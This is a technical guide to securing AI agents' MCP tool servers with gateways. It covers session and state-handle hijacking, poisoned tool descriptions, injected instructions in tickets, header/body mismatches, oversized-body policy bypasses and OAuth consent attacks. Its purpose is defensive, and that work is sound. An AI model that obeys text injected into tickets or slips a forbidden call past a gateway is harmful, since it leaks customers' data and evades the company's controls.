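A restricted account makes the operating system check each file that the server opens. It can also protect the wrapper, because a server running under its own account cannot edit a policy file that belongs to an administrator or stop a wrapper that runs under a different account. The company can also give only the server's account access to the ticket folder, and let the agent start programs under that account only through the wrapper. An agent with a shell could still run `file-server` directly, but that copy could not read the tickets. A restricted account is simpler than a container but usually leaves more exposed, since every account can read many files on a typical machine and the server can still use the network.

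Managed configuration ensures that the start command includes the wrapper. An administrator owns the file that lists the servers, and the client ignores entries from anywhere else. Without this control, an agent that can write to the file can remove the wrapper or add an unwrapped server. PolicyLayer's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* warns that a malicious software dependency or a poisoned code repository can make the same changes. Each entry should specify the exact program, arguments and version of any package it downloads. An approved package can still be harmful, so managed configuration works best with a container or a restricted account.

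An egress proxy limits where a server can send what it has read. The file tool needs no network access, so the company can remove that access entirely. The local ticket package must reach the vendor's service, so an egress proxy can allow that destination and refuse others, including internal addresses that an attacker might try to reach through a forged request. The container's network settings or the machine's firewall must block every route that bypasses the proxy, because a hostile program can ignore the proxy address set in its environment.

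## Remote tool servers over Streamable HTTP

To put a gateway in front of a remote tool server, the company changes a web address instead of a start command. The client then sends its ticket requests to the gateway, which forwards them to the help-desk vendor. What the gateway has to do depends on the MCP revision in use. The 28 July 2026 revision rebuilt the Streamable HTTP transport, and gateways will probably have to support both it and the previous revision, of 25 November 2025, for some time.

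### One call under two revisions

Under the 2025 revision, the client has to complete a handshake before it can ask for ticket 8812. If the vendor's server uses sessions, which are optional, Model Context Protocol's *Transports* prescribes these steps:

1. The client POSTs an `initialize` request with its protocol version and the features it supports.
2. The server replies with its own details and assigns a session identifier in the `MCP-Session-Id` header.
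3. The client POSTs a short notification that it is ready.
4. The client POSTs the `read_ticket` call with the session identifier, which it must also include in every later request.

The client may also open a stream from the server with an HTTP GET request. The server can use this stream to send notifications and requests of its own, for example to ask the user for a missing detail. The client answers each request in a separate POST. If a stream breaks, the client can reconnect and name the last event it received, and the server may resend any later events.

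Under the 2026 revision, the client makes the same call in a single POST with these headers:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_ticket
```

The body is the JSON message from the first section. `MCP-Protocol-Version`, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` repeat values from that body, and `Accept` lists the two formats the server may reply in. The handshake, the session identifier and the GET stream have been removed.

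### What the changes mean for a proxy

In the older design, a load balancer had to send all of a session's requests to the copy of the server that had created the session, and the copies often shared a store of session data. Any copy can now serve any request, according to the Model Context Protocol release candidate announcement. This also simplifies access control, because each request carries the caller's token and the name of the tool, so any copy of the gateway can check it against current permissions without a record of how the session began.

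Some connections still last a long time. To receive notice of changes to the tool list, a client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request, and the server keeps the response open as a stream. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, suggests handling these streams on separate machines from ordinary calls, because a gateway that scales down after a burst of calls could disconnect thousands of listeners.

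The 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol requires the server to cancel a request when its response stream closes, whereas under the 2025 revision servers were not supposed to treat a lost connection as a cancellation. A gateway with a short timeout can therefore cancel slow calls by accident. The server also cannot resend a lost response. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the client has to issue the request again with a new `id`. If the connection breaks just after the vendor has posted a reply to a customer, the second attempt could post it twice, and the gateway would log two permitted calls.

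Gateways can now supervise a server's questions more easily because they no longer have to follow requests that arrive from the server on a separate stream. A server that needs more information returns an interim result containing its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. The gateway must check the repeated call as a new one, since the arguments could have changed. The interim result can also include a block of data called `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged. A malicious client could alter it, so Körbächer advises servers to check it every time.

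The new headers let a gateway read the operation and the tool's name without parsing the body. Körbächer gives the example of a rule limiting each tenant to ten `execute_sql` calls per minute, which many gateways could not previously enforce. A server can also mark simple arguments, such as a region, for the client to copy into separate headers. The gateway still has to terminate TLS, because TLS encrypts headers along with the body. It should apply header-based rules only to requests under the 2026 revision, which requires servers to check that the headers match the body.

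A header rule that checks only the tool's name, like the gateway's earlier policy, cannot stop a `post_reply` call that contains the configuration file. Rules on arguments copied into headers can also fail, because clients encode non-ASCII values in Base64, which represents data as plain characters. A rule for the region "São Paulo" fails unless the gateway decodes the header first.

### Session hijacking

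Under the older revision, an attacker who obtains or guesses a session identifier may be able to use someone else's session. Model Context Protocol describes two forms of this attack, and both require the server to accept the identifier as proof of the caller's identity.

In impersonation, the attacker sends calls with the support agent's identifier, and the server treats them as the agent's own. The attacker could then read customers' tickets without presenting a token. These calls can bypass the company's gateway if the attacker can reach the vendor's server directly.

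The other form puts the attacker's content into the agent's session, and it affects services that run several copies of a server with a shared event queue. The attacker sends a malicious event to one copy under the agent's identifier, and that copy adds it to the queue. The copy that serves the agent then delivers the event as if it were genuine. The attacker may be able to insert instructions for the model or change the client's list of available tools. The gateway receives the message from an approved server over a valid TLS connection.

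The main defense is to verify authorization on every request and never use a session for authentication. The Model Context Protocol also requires unpredictable session identifiers and recommends storing session data under both the user's identity and the session identifier. The server takes the user's identity from the verified token, so an attacker who guesses an identifier but uses a different account does not reach the victim's data. Expiring or replacing identifiers limits how long a stolen one is useful. A gateway that logs complete headers should omit the session identifier header, since the log would otherwise contain live identifiers.

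The 2026 revision removes sessions from the protocol, but applications still need to keep data between calls. Suppose the vendor lets an agent build a long reply in stages. The `start_draft` tool returns a `draft_id`, and the agent passes that value, called a handle, to `add_to_draft` on later calls. The maintainers prefer handles to hidden session data because handles are visible to the model, which can use them across several tools.

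That visibility also creates a risk. Unlike a session identifier, which traveled in a header that the model had no need to read, a handle sits in the model's context next to the text of ticket 8812. Körbächer points out that a prompt injection could read and reuse it. If the server does not check who owns a draft, anyone with the handle can open or change the draft. Model Context Protocol calls this "state handle hijacking" and, much as it does for sessions, recommends tying each handle to the authenticated user and rejecting it from anyone else. On a server with no authentication, the handle is the only protection, so it should be hard to guess and expire soon.

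A gateway can undermine this repair if it uses one vendor account for all employees. The vendor then cannot tell which employee each draft belongs to, so the gateway would have to keep track of that itself.

### Caching tool lists

Agents request tool lists often, and the lists rarely change. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) therefore requires servers to attach two fields to lists and a few other results. `ttlMs` sets how many milliseconds a client may treat the result as fresh, and `cacheScope` determines who may share the stored copy.

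A public result contains nothing specific to a user, so a shared gateway may store it and serve it to anyone. A private result may be reused only within the authorization context that produced it. In Model Context Protocol's example, a different access token requires a different cache. A gateway that stores private tool lists by server name alone would break this rule and could show one employee another's tools.

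A shared proxy also has to match the request's method and any parameters that affect the result, such as the page number of a long list. It must not store the result of a call that the client repeated with a user's answers, because those answers are not part of the cache key. If the server announces a change, the stored copy becomes outdated immediately, even if it has not expired. Tool call results have no caching fields, so the gateway should still forward each `read_ticket` call to the vendor.

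The vendor may offer the same tools to everyone and correctly mark its list as public, but the company's gateway removes any tools a caller isn't allowed to use. The safest arrangement is for the gateway to store the vendor's full list, filter it separately for each caller, and mark each filtered list as private. If a filtered list were still marked public, another cache between the gateway and the agents could pass it to a different caller.

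A server can also choose the wrong scope. If the vendor marks an administrator's tool list as public, the support agent might receive the description of a `delete_ticket` tool. This should not let it delete anything, because the server must check permissions itself and not rely on `cacheScope`. But Körbächer is right to treat the mistake as a security bug, since descriptions can reveal internal details and influence the model.

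A poisoned description does more damage in a shared cache because every agent that uses the gateway receives it until the cached copy expires, even if the vendor has already corrected the original. The company can reduce this risk by comparing each new list with the approved descriptions before storing it. It also needs a way to clear the cache by hand.

### How exposed public servers are

Even a well-configured gateway cannot protect a server that also accepts calls from unknown clients. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) used four scans from July 2026 to measure how common such servers are on the public internet. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including public records of TLS certificates, software registries, MCP directories and internet scanning services. The largest scan had 4,110 candidates. Padilla counted an address as an MCP server only if it completed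 a protocol handshake.

The four scans yielded 640 distinct servers. Padilla then ran automated tests on 414 of them, which included calling their tools and examining the replies. Of those, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

Some of the 380 used fixed tokens or API keys, so it would be wrong to say that 91.8% had no authentication, although the paper sometimes does. In a separate count from one scan, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let callers use tools without any credential. Both percentages probably overstate the problem among remote servers in general, because Padilla's scanner had no credentials and the tests excluded servers that turned it away. Still, 106 open servers in one scan is a serious finding. Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication, judging mainly by their names and descriptions.

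Padilla reviewed the most convincing test results by hand and filed 68 security advisories, 19 of which were public at the time of writing. The paper describes three of the confirmed flaws:

- `lectorium-corpus-mcp` placed search text directly into a database query, which let a caller change the query. The maintainer has released a patch.
- `epwforge` had a tool that fetched any web address, including internal ones. The repair limits it to approved domains.
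- `frootai` inserted a caller's text into its model's instructions without separating the two. A patch now escapes the characters that a caller could use to start a new set of instructions.

The evidence for `epwforge` is weaker than the paper suggests. A request to an internal cloud address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the baseline. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but doesn't show that the internal service answered or would have released credentials.

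Of the 464 servers in one scan, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. A company that blocks known bad servers by address would therefore have to update its list constantly. An allow-list of the few servers it has approved would be much easier to maintain.

Padilla attributes the lack of authentication to MCP's origins as a local protocol and recommends that software kits turn on OAuth by default for HTTP servers, so that developers would have to deliberately choose to run an open one.

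### An employee adds a server directly

For remote traffic, coverage is the share of calls to a server that pass through the gateway. The gateway receives a call only if someone has configured the client to use it or has blocked the other routes. Calls that bypass the gateway do not appear in its log, but the company could find some of them by comparing that log with the vendor's record of calls to the company's account.

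The simplest way to bypass the gateway is to enter the server's own address in the client. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* points out that this may take just one new line in the client's settings. If someone adds the ticket server this way, the tool works, but no company policy is applied to its calls.

For a server the company has approved, the best way to block employees' direct connections from any device or network is to make the server accept connections only from the gateway. If the company runs the server, it can put it on a private network that only the gateway can reach, or require a client certificate, which proves the caller's identity during the TLS handshake. If a vendor runs it, the vendor may be able to restrict the company's account to the gateway's network address or to a credential that only the gateway holds.

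This does not stop an employee from using an unknown server whose owner will accept the calls, so the company has to control the client or the network. Managed configuration can limit a client to approved servers, but the company has to repeat the setting in every AI application its employees use. A network rule does not depend on the application. Cloudflare, which sells such controls, describes a web gateway that decrypts TLS, links each request to a user and device, and inspects its destination and protocol headers. Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* describes how to find connections that the IT department did not know about.

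Network rules work only on networks and devices that the company manages, so they may not cover an employee's own laptop on a home connection. Without TLS decryption, an egress proxy can still block unapproved domains, but it may be unable to distinguish a vendor's MCP server from an ordinary website on the same domain. The support agent's cloud machine needs only a few destinations, so the company can block everything except the gateway and the other services the machine requires.

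### The AI provider's cloud makes the connection

An employee can also use a remote server without any direct connection from the company's network. When someone adds a custom connector to Claude, Anthropic connects to the server from its own cloud, even if that person uses the desktop application. The company's egress proxy carries only the employee's encrypted conversation with Anthropic. If the connector points to the help-desk vendor, the calls go from Anthropic to the vendor and bypass the company's gateway. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, connects from the user's machine, so a company that uses both products has to cover both routes.

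The company can enter its gateway's address in the connector and make the ticket server refuse connections from anywhere else. Anthropic's cloud must then be able to reach the gateway. A firewall rule can limit access to Anthropic's address ranges, but other Anthropic customers send requests from the same cloud, so the gateway also needs to check a token on each request. Anthropic does not forward users' identifiers or addresses to servers and names OAuth as the only way to tell individual users apart.

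A private tunnel avoids opening the gateway to the internet. A program inside the company's network makes an outbound connection to the AI provider, and the provider sends its tool calls back over that connection. Anthropic offers such tunnels as a research preview. In the design Anthropic describes, the infrastructure company Cloudflare carries the traffic but cannot read it, because a second layer of TLS ends at a small proxy inside the customer's network. That proxy checks that the destination is a private address and chooses a server by host name.

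A tunnel provides a route into the network, but the company still has to decide which calls to allow. Anthropic's tunnel does not authenticate to the tool servers, so each server should require OAuth. A tunnel that leads straight to a server creates another path around the gateway, so the company should point the tunnel at the gateway and let only the gateway reach the server. The company must also guard the tunnel's credentials, since an attacker with the tunnel token and one of the private TLS keys could impersonate the proxy and read requests, including the OAuth tokens in them.

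OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a similar arrangement. A program called `tunnel-client` polls OpenAI for waiting requests, forwards them to the private server and returns the replies. It can also start a local server over stdio, and the company could then give it the command for a wrapper. The tunnel does not record individual requests as events in ChatGPT's compliance logs, although the connected application's usual logs still apply. A gateway behind the tunnel would give the company its own record of each call.

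### An older client still uses HTTP+SSE

HTTP+SSE, the transport that Streamable HTTP replaced, uses two addresses. The client opens a stream with a GET request to the first, and the server's first event contains the second, where the client POSTs its messages. Replies come back on the stream. Many servers may keep this transport running for old clients. Model Context Protocol (2026) now sets a year-long phase-out for it.

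A server that supports both transports also keeps its old addresses open, and clients can call the same tools through them. If the gateway's rules cover only the new `/mcp` address, these calls bypass the rules. Requests to the old addresses also lack the headers that carry the tool's name, so rules based on those headers cannot control them, and network monitoring that looks for MCP headers may miss them.

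Newer clients that support both transports can also fall back to HTTP+SSE. They are supposed to try Streamable HTTP first. If they receive a 400, 404 or 405 error without a recognized MCP error in the body, they try a GET request for the old stream. A gateway that refuses a call with a bare 400 error could therefore prompt the client to try again over HTTP+SSE. If the gateway forwards that traffic without checking it, the refused call can still reach the server.

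The company should turn off the old addresses on servers it controls and block them at the gateway. If an important client cannot change yet, the gateway can send its traffic through a separate path that reads message bodies and matches each reply on the stream to its call. The server should still accept connections only from the gateway, and the company should set a date for closing the old path. Körbächer recommends doing the same for every endpoint that predates the 2026 revision.

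## When the proxy and the server read a request differently

Even if the company closes every path around its gateway, the gateway's check protects the ticket server only if the server carries out the same request the gateway checked. The two requests can differ because a gateway acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the upstream server (agentgateway, 2026), so the upstream server may receive a request that the gateway wrote itself.

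*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three properties that keep the request the proxy reads the same as the one the server reads. Tool arguments stay in their intended HTTP fields, a policy can detect whether it received the whole request, and a session stays with the upstream server the gateway opened it for. Earlier versions of agentgateway violated all three.

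### Keeping arguments in their fields

If the help desk offers an ordinary web API but no MCP server, Agentgateway can read the API's OpenAPI description, a machine-readable list of its addresses and parameters, and present each operation to the agent as a tool. When the agent calls `read_ticket`, the gateway turns the JSON arguments into a new HTTP request, such as one for `/tickets/8812`.

Before version 0.12.0, agentgateway inserted the argument values without cleaning them. A question mark in a web address ends the path and begins the query, so an argument containing one could add a query parameter. An argument could also add headers, according to the advisory text in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The policy would have approved a call to read one ticket, while the API received options that nobody had approved. The flaw affected only gateways that used this translation feature.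 *CVE-2026-29791 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists version 0.12.0 as the fix.

A researcher known as spacewander found the same fault in three other gateways: Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. The four projects use different programming languages and HTTP libraries, which suggests the mistake is easy to make whenever a gateway builds one kind of request out of another.

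Agentgateway now percent-encodes the values it puts into paths and queries, writing special characters as codes. The argument `8812?full=true` becomes `8812%3Ffull%3Dtrue`, so the API looks for a ticket with that name. The gateway also accepts only headers that the OpenAPI description declares, and an argument cannot replace a protected header or one already present.

The operator still has to review the description. If it declares a header that selects a customer's account, the model can fill in that header with the wrong customer, even if the value is encoded correctly.

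### Knowing whether the policy saw everything

Gateways usually limit how much of a request body they hold for inspection, since a huge body could use up their memory and delay streaming. Before version 1.4.0, when a body exceeded the limit, agentgateway gave its policies only the first part, with no sign that anything was missing, and then forwarded the whole body.

Guan tested this with a rule that refused any request containing a certain string. The rule blocked a small request containing the string, but not a larger one in which the string came after the limit. The upstream server read the whole document, including the part the rule hadn't checked.

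Version 1.4.0, released on 27 July 2026, gives policies two values for inspecting a request's body. `request.body` is available only if the complete body fits within the limit. `request.bodyPrefix` contains the full body if it fits and otherwise the first part, so it suits rules about how a body begins, such as a check for a file type's opening bytes. A rule that looks for a word anywhere in the body needs `request.body`, and the operator has to decide what happens when that value is missing.

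### Why a failed deny rule lets a request through

According to agentgateway's *HTTP authorization*, the gateway treats a rule's expression as false if it refers to a missing value. Deny and allow rules take effect only when their expressions are true, so such a deny rule refuses nothing and such an allow rule permits nothing. An allow-list refuses any request that no rule permits. A require rule that refers to a missing value refuses the request.

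The company could try to keep the word `CONFIDENTIAL` out of its requests in three ways. In this table, each rule is the only one in its policy, and `text` stands for `string(request.body)`:

| Rule | Small body without the word | Small body with the word | Body over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny: text.contains("CONFIDENTIAL")` | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| `require: !text.contains("CONFIDENTIAL")` | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
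| `allow: !text.contains("CONFIDENTIAL")` | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

In a longer policy, a second allow rule could still permit the oversized request, so the require rule is the safest choice for a condition every request must meet.

Upgrading to 1.4.0 removes some protection for a company that keeps its deny rule. The old version would have caught the word if it appeared near the start of an oversized body, but the new version cannot evaluate the rule and forwards the request. According to agentgateway, version 1.6 fixes this for MCP traffic by rejecting oversized requests with a 413 error, the HTTP code for content that is too large.

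Missing tokens cause the same problem. The rule `deny: jwt.aud != "my-service"` is meant to refuse callers whose tokens are for another service, but it does not refuse a caller with no token, because the rule fails when `jwt.aud` has no value. The rule `require: jwt.aud == "my-service"` does refuse that caller. An operator might notice a crashed policy service, but here the gateway is working as documented, and a caller can trigger the failure by omitting the token.

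For HTTP requests, the same documentation supports Jausovec's account of the order in which agentgateway applies its rules, not Oh's.

### Keeping a session with its upstream

Under the older MCP revisions, a session identifier lets a gateway find the upstream connection it opened earlier. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway did not check whether a new request was meant for the same upstream. It applied the policy for the new request but sent the request over the session's existing connection.

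Guan reproduced the fault with two routes. The route to a sensitive server had a policy that refused all traffic, and the route to another server had a policy that allowed all traffic. The strict policy did not prevent a client from opening its own session with the sensitive server, so the client did not need to steal one. When the client used that session on the permissive route, agentgateway applied the permissive policy and sent the tool call to the sensitive server.

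The advisory, GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10. It affected gateways that used sessions and had several upstreams on different routes. Agentgateway now records the chosen upstream with each session and rejects any request that selects a different one.

A company that moves its support agent to the sessionless 2026 revision still needs this repair if any older client remains, because the gateway supports both kinds of client by default, according to agentgateway's *MCP spec compatibility*. The operator should also check what else the gateway stores between requests. Authentication and rate limits can have their own stored state, as Guan notes, and removing MCP sessions does not affect it.

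### When the headers and the body disagree

Because the 2026 revision repeats the operation and the tool's name in HTTP headers, each request contains two statements of what the client wants, and they can conflict. Here is a shortened request from a client that someone has modified:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_ticket
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
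  "id": 57,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "post_reply", ... }
}
```

A gateway that reads only the headers sees a call to `read_ticket` and lets it through. The server reads the body, which asks for `post_reply`. Model Context Protocol requires the server to compare the two and reject the request with a 400 status and this error:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 57,
  "error": {
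    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Header mismatch: Mcp-Name header value 'read_ticket' does not match body value 'post_reply'"
  }
}
```

Without this rule, a malicious client could disguise a forbidden operation, escape a rate limit by naming another tenant, or send a request to a less secure region than the one it belongs in, according to the proposal behind the headers.

Developers could easily get some details of the comparison wrong. The server must decode Base64 values first, and it should treat `42` and `42.0` as the same integer. A missing required header also counts as a failure. Some mismatches are accidental. The server may have changed which arguments the client should copy into headers, in which case the client should fetch the tool list again and retry. Anyone who monitors these errors should search for the code -32020. Körbächer warns that the documentation for the official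 C# kit still shows an earlier number, -32001.

A gateway that parses the body must make the same comparison. It may return a 400 status without a JSON error, but including the error keeps clients from falling back to HTTP+SSE.

Servers that follow the revision of 25 November 2025 have no duty to make this comparison. A client can send one of them an older request with `Mcp-Name: read_ticket` added, and the server can ignore the header and run whatever the body contains. Model Context Protocol therefore advises a proxy that bases its policy on these headers to check the protocol version and refuse requests with an older version or none. In agentgateway, Körbächer writes this as a require rule:

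```yaml
authorization:
  rules:
    - require: 'request.headers["mcp-protocol-version"] == "2026-07-28"'
```

Older clients then need a separate route where the gateway reads the body, as clients that use HTTP+SSE do.

A header that matches the request body shows only that the client sent the same value twice. Both may name another customer's account, and the Model Context Protocol requires checking such values against the authenticated user's permissions before granting access.

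### How closely the official kits follow the specification

A gateway that relies on the headers depends on the server to check them, and many developers leave such checks to an official software kit. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that two of these kits fail to enforce. They used the 2025 revision, so their results do not cover the new header rule, but they give an idea of how reliable the kits are.

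The researchers compared the protocol's machine-readable schema with the kits' data models, and used a language model to search the code for missing checks on behavior. They then tested the suspected gaps, usually by running the kit on a message it should have rejected. The tests confirmed only 5 of the 39 gaps the language model had flagged.

Researchers confirmed 13 gaps in version 1.26.0 of the Python kit and 19 in version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript kit, and the kits' developers reproduced them. For example, the Python kit accepted 1001 for a value that must be between 0 and 1. Most of the gaps concerned formats, such as a web address field that accepted any text. The kits enforce most of the schema. In Python, 11 of the gaps came from the schema, compared with 227 field constraints that the researchers could match to the kit's code.

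Both kits passed all 42 official conformance checks that applied to them, despite these gaps. The tests mostly send valid messages, so they can show that a server works without showing that it rejects bad input.

Sun and colleagues also sent malformed values to 32 public servers written in TypeScript. All 32 accepted two malformed web addresses in the opening handshake, but 15 of the 21 that supported resource requests rejected a malformed one outright. Some applications evidently have stricter checks than the kit, but a gateway cannot determine which ones.

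*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) reported a far larger number, 1,270 unimplemented clauses across all ten official kits, with about 14% false positives. Much of the difference comes from counting clauses that are not unconditional requirements. Only 59 of the 275 clauses in the specification studied are unconditional, so a kit can omit many of the others and still comply.

Yang and colleagues' claim that 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions are exploitable is hard to accept. Their main example is that the Python kit does not notify clients when a server changes its tools, which would let a malicious server change a description unnoticed. But a malicious server could leave out the notification with any kit. The evidence that the omissions exist is stronger, since maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports they submitted.

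Of the schema gaps that Sun and colleagues confirmed, 6 occurred only in the Python kit and 11 only in the TypeScript kit. If a gateway is built with one kit and a server with the other, one can accept a message that the other rejects. Most of these differences would not get a forbidden call past a policy, but the company should still send its ticket server a mismatched request and confirm that the error comes back.

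### Parse once and reject what is ambiguous

A gateway is safest if it parses each request once, applies every rule to the result, and builds the outgoing request from that result. If it checks one copy and forwards another, any difference between them may let a request bypass the policy, which is how the oversized body got past agentgateway's rule. The parsed result should also include the choice of upstream, so that the gateway cannot pair one route's policy with another route's connection.

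This design does not help if the gateway misreads the request. Envoy AI Gateway, another open-source product, ignored capitalization in field names, although JSON-RPC treats names that differ in case as different fields. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) explains that a request could contain the tool-name field in two capitalizations, and the gateway would pick the non-standard one and write its value into the request it forwarded. A stricter proxy in front of Envoy would have approved one tool while the server ran another.

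The database rates this flaw as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and version 0.6.0 fixes it. Envoy forwarded what it had parsed, but it should have refused the request because two programs could reasonably read it differently. A proxy should also refuse a message if it repeats a field, its header contradicts its body, its body is too large to inspect or its session belongs to another upstream.

A strict gateway will break some harmless clients that send untidy messages. A gateway also cannot remove everything it does not understand, because Model Context Protocol requires proxies to forward unrecognized `Mcp-Param` headers. Model Context Protocol's *StandardHeaderValidator*, the documentation for the PHP kit's header check, notes that such a header may be meant for another program further along the path.

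The company can test its gateway by placing a dummy server behind it that records every request exactly as it arrives. It can then send ambiguous requests through the gateway and compare the recordings with the gateway's log. The gateway should refuse most of these requests. If one gets through, the recording should show the same tool, arguments and destination that the policy approved. This comparison doesn't test whether the policy was right to approve them.

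## Whose authority the proxy uses

A gateway that forwards exactly the call it approved still has to attach a credential. The help-desk vendor's server uses that credential to determine which tickets the call can access. If the credential belongs to the gateway, the server may allow something that the employee behind the call could not have done with their own credential.

### The confused deputy

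A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory so it could record usage statistics, and the same directory contained the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

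That user never obtained the compiler's permission, so this case differs from credential theft. When a thief takes a credential and uses it elsewhere, the owner can revoke it. Storing a confused deputy's credential more safely or replacing it does not help, because the credential never leaves the deputy.

Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's and its own, because the compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. If users could pass on only the capabilities they already held, the user could not have given the compiler a capability for the billing file.

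The company's gateway is in much the same position as the compiler. It receives a ticket number from the agent and holds a vendor credential that may open every ticket. Maya, a support employee, may read ordinary tickets but not legal complaints. If the gateway uses one vendor account for everyone and checks only that Maya may call `read_ticket`, her agent can read a legal complaint by supplying its number.

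The agent can also be a confused deputy, because ticket 8812 may cause it to read the configuration file with the authority the company gave it. A better vendor credential does not stop the agent from posting the file in a reply, because Maya is allowed to post replies.

### The OAuth consent attack

The gateway needs Maya's consent to get a vendor token in her name. It sends her browser to the vendor's authorization server, where she logs in and approves. The browser then returns to the gateway with an authorization code, a short-lived value that the gateway exchanges for a token. Maya's MCP client gets a token for the gateway through a similar process. Maya therefore grants two permissions, one for the client to use the gateway and one for the gateway to use the vendor.

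Model Context Protocol describes an attack in which a stranger's client gets the first permission because Maya once granted the second. It requires four conditions at once:

- The gateway uses one fixed client identifier with the vendor, whichever MCP client the request came from.
- The gateway allows dynamic registration, so any program can sign up as a client and choose the address that receives its codes.
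- The vendor's authorization server stores a cookie in Maya's browser after she approves the gateway, and skips the consent screen next time.
- The gateway does not ask Maya to approve each new client.

After Maya has connected normally, the attacker registers a client and persuades her to open a link that starts a login for that client. The vendor recognizes the gateway's identifier and the cookie, so it doesn't show Maya a consent screen. The gateway then sends its own authorization code to the address of the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that lets the attacker use the gateway as Maya.

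The attacker never receives the vendor's token, because the gateway keeps it and uses it on the attacker's behalf. PKCE, which checks that the program redeeming a login code is the one that started the login, does not prevent this attack because the attacker started the login and has the matching secret.

Removing any one condition stops the attack as described, although the company cannot remove all of them by itself:

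| Condition | Repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed client identifier | Register a separate identifier with the vendor for each MCP client | The vendor may not support this |
| Dynamic registration | Accept only clients that an administrator has registered | Each new client needs an administrator's time |
| Remembered consent | Have the vendor ask every time | The vendor controls this, and its screen would name the gateway, not the attacker's client |
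| No consent for each client | Show the gateway's own consent page before the vendor's login | The user has to notice an unfamiliar client |

The Model Context Protocol requires the last repair. The page must name the client, the permissions it wants and the return address that will receive the code. The gateway must remember approvals separately for each user and client. It must set the cookie that tracks an approved login only after the user agrees, because an attacker's link could otherwise skip the page. It must also check that the return address exactly matches the registered one, but that would not stop this attacker, who registered their own address.

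The 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration in favor of client ID metadata documents. A client's identifier is the web address where it publishes its name and permitted return addresses. This change may not remove the condition, since an attacker can publish such a document too. A gateway that adopts these documents should keep its consent page. It can also limit clients to approved domains, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) permits.

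### Token passthrough and token exchange

The gateway could avoid obtaining vendor tokens by forwarding whatever token the agent sends. This is called token passthrough: an MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was intended for that server, then passes it upstream. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* forbids this, and the rule covers the gateway because it acts as a server to the agent.

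With token passthrough, the agent has a token the vendor accepts, so it can also call the vendor directly and bypass the gateway's policy and log. Passthrough also makes investigations harder. The gateway may be unable to read a token the vendor issued, and so be unable to identify which client sent the call. The vendor's log may attribute the call to someone other than the gateway that forwarded it. A thief with a stolen token could also use passthrough to extract data through the gateway.

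Under the permitted design, each call uses two tokens. The client requests a token for the gateway, naming the gateway as the audience in a `resource` parameter, and the gateway uses a separate token for the vendor.

The protocol does not specify how the gateway gets the separate token. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) notes that a server's authentication to the services behind it is outside the MCP specification. *MCPs identity crisis* (peteski22, 2025) criticizes the June 2025 revision for banning passthrough without offering a standard alternative, and argues that even official implementations could not follow the advice.

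Token exchange, an OAuth standard, is one way to fill this gap. A program presents the user's token to an authorization server and receives a new one intended for a different service. The authorization server can refuse the exchange, but it has no such chance with passthrough, where the user's original token is simply forwarded. The new token can identify both the user and the agent acting for them.

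Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, use this method when an agent calls their gateway for a user. The most common mistake they report is checking the incoming token against the gateway's audience. That token is still addressed to the agent's application, and only the new token is addressed to the gateway.

### One request under two arrangements

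Maya asks the support agent to read ticket 8812. After a token exchange, the agent calls the gateway with a token that contains these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://gateway.company.example/mcp",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, here the company's login service, and `aud` is the audience. `sub` identifies the user, and `act` identifies the program acting for the user. The gateway's earlier policy required `jwt.sub` to be `support-agent`, so it would refuse this call. The company has to move that condition to the `act` field, and it can also add rules about Maya.

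The gateway now needs a vendor token. With a shared service account, it attaches a credential for an account called `company-gateway`. With delegated identity, it attaches a token that still identifies Maya:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.helpdesk.example",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The agent's call is the same in both cases, but the vendor handles it differently:

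| | Shared service account | Delegated identity |
|---|---|---|
| User in the agent's token | `maya` | `maya` |
| User in the gateway's vendor token | `company-gateway` | `maya` |
| Tickets the vendor allows | All that the shared account may read | Those that Maya may read |
| Entry in the vendor's log | `company-gateway` read 8812 | `maya`, through `support-agent`, read 8812 |
| Where to find Maya's part in it | The gateway's log only | Both logs |

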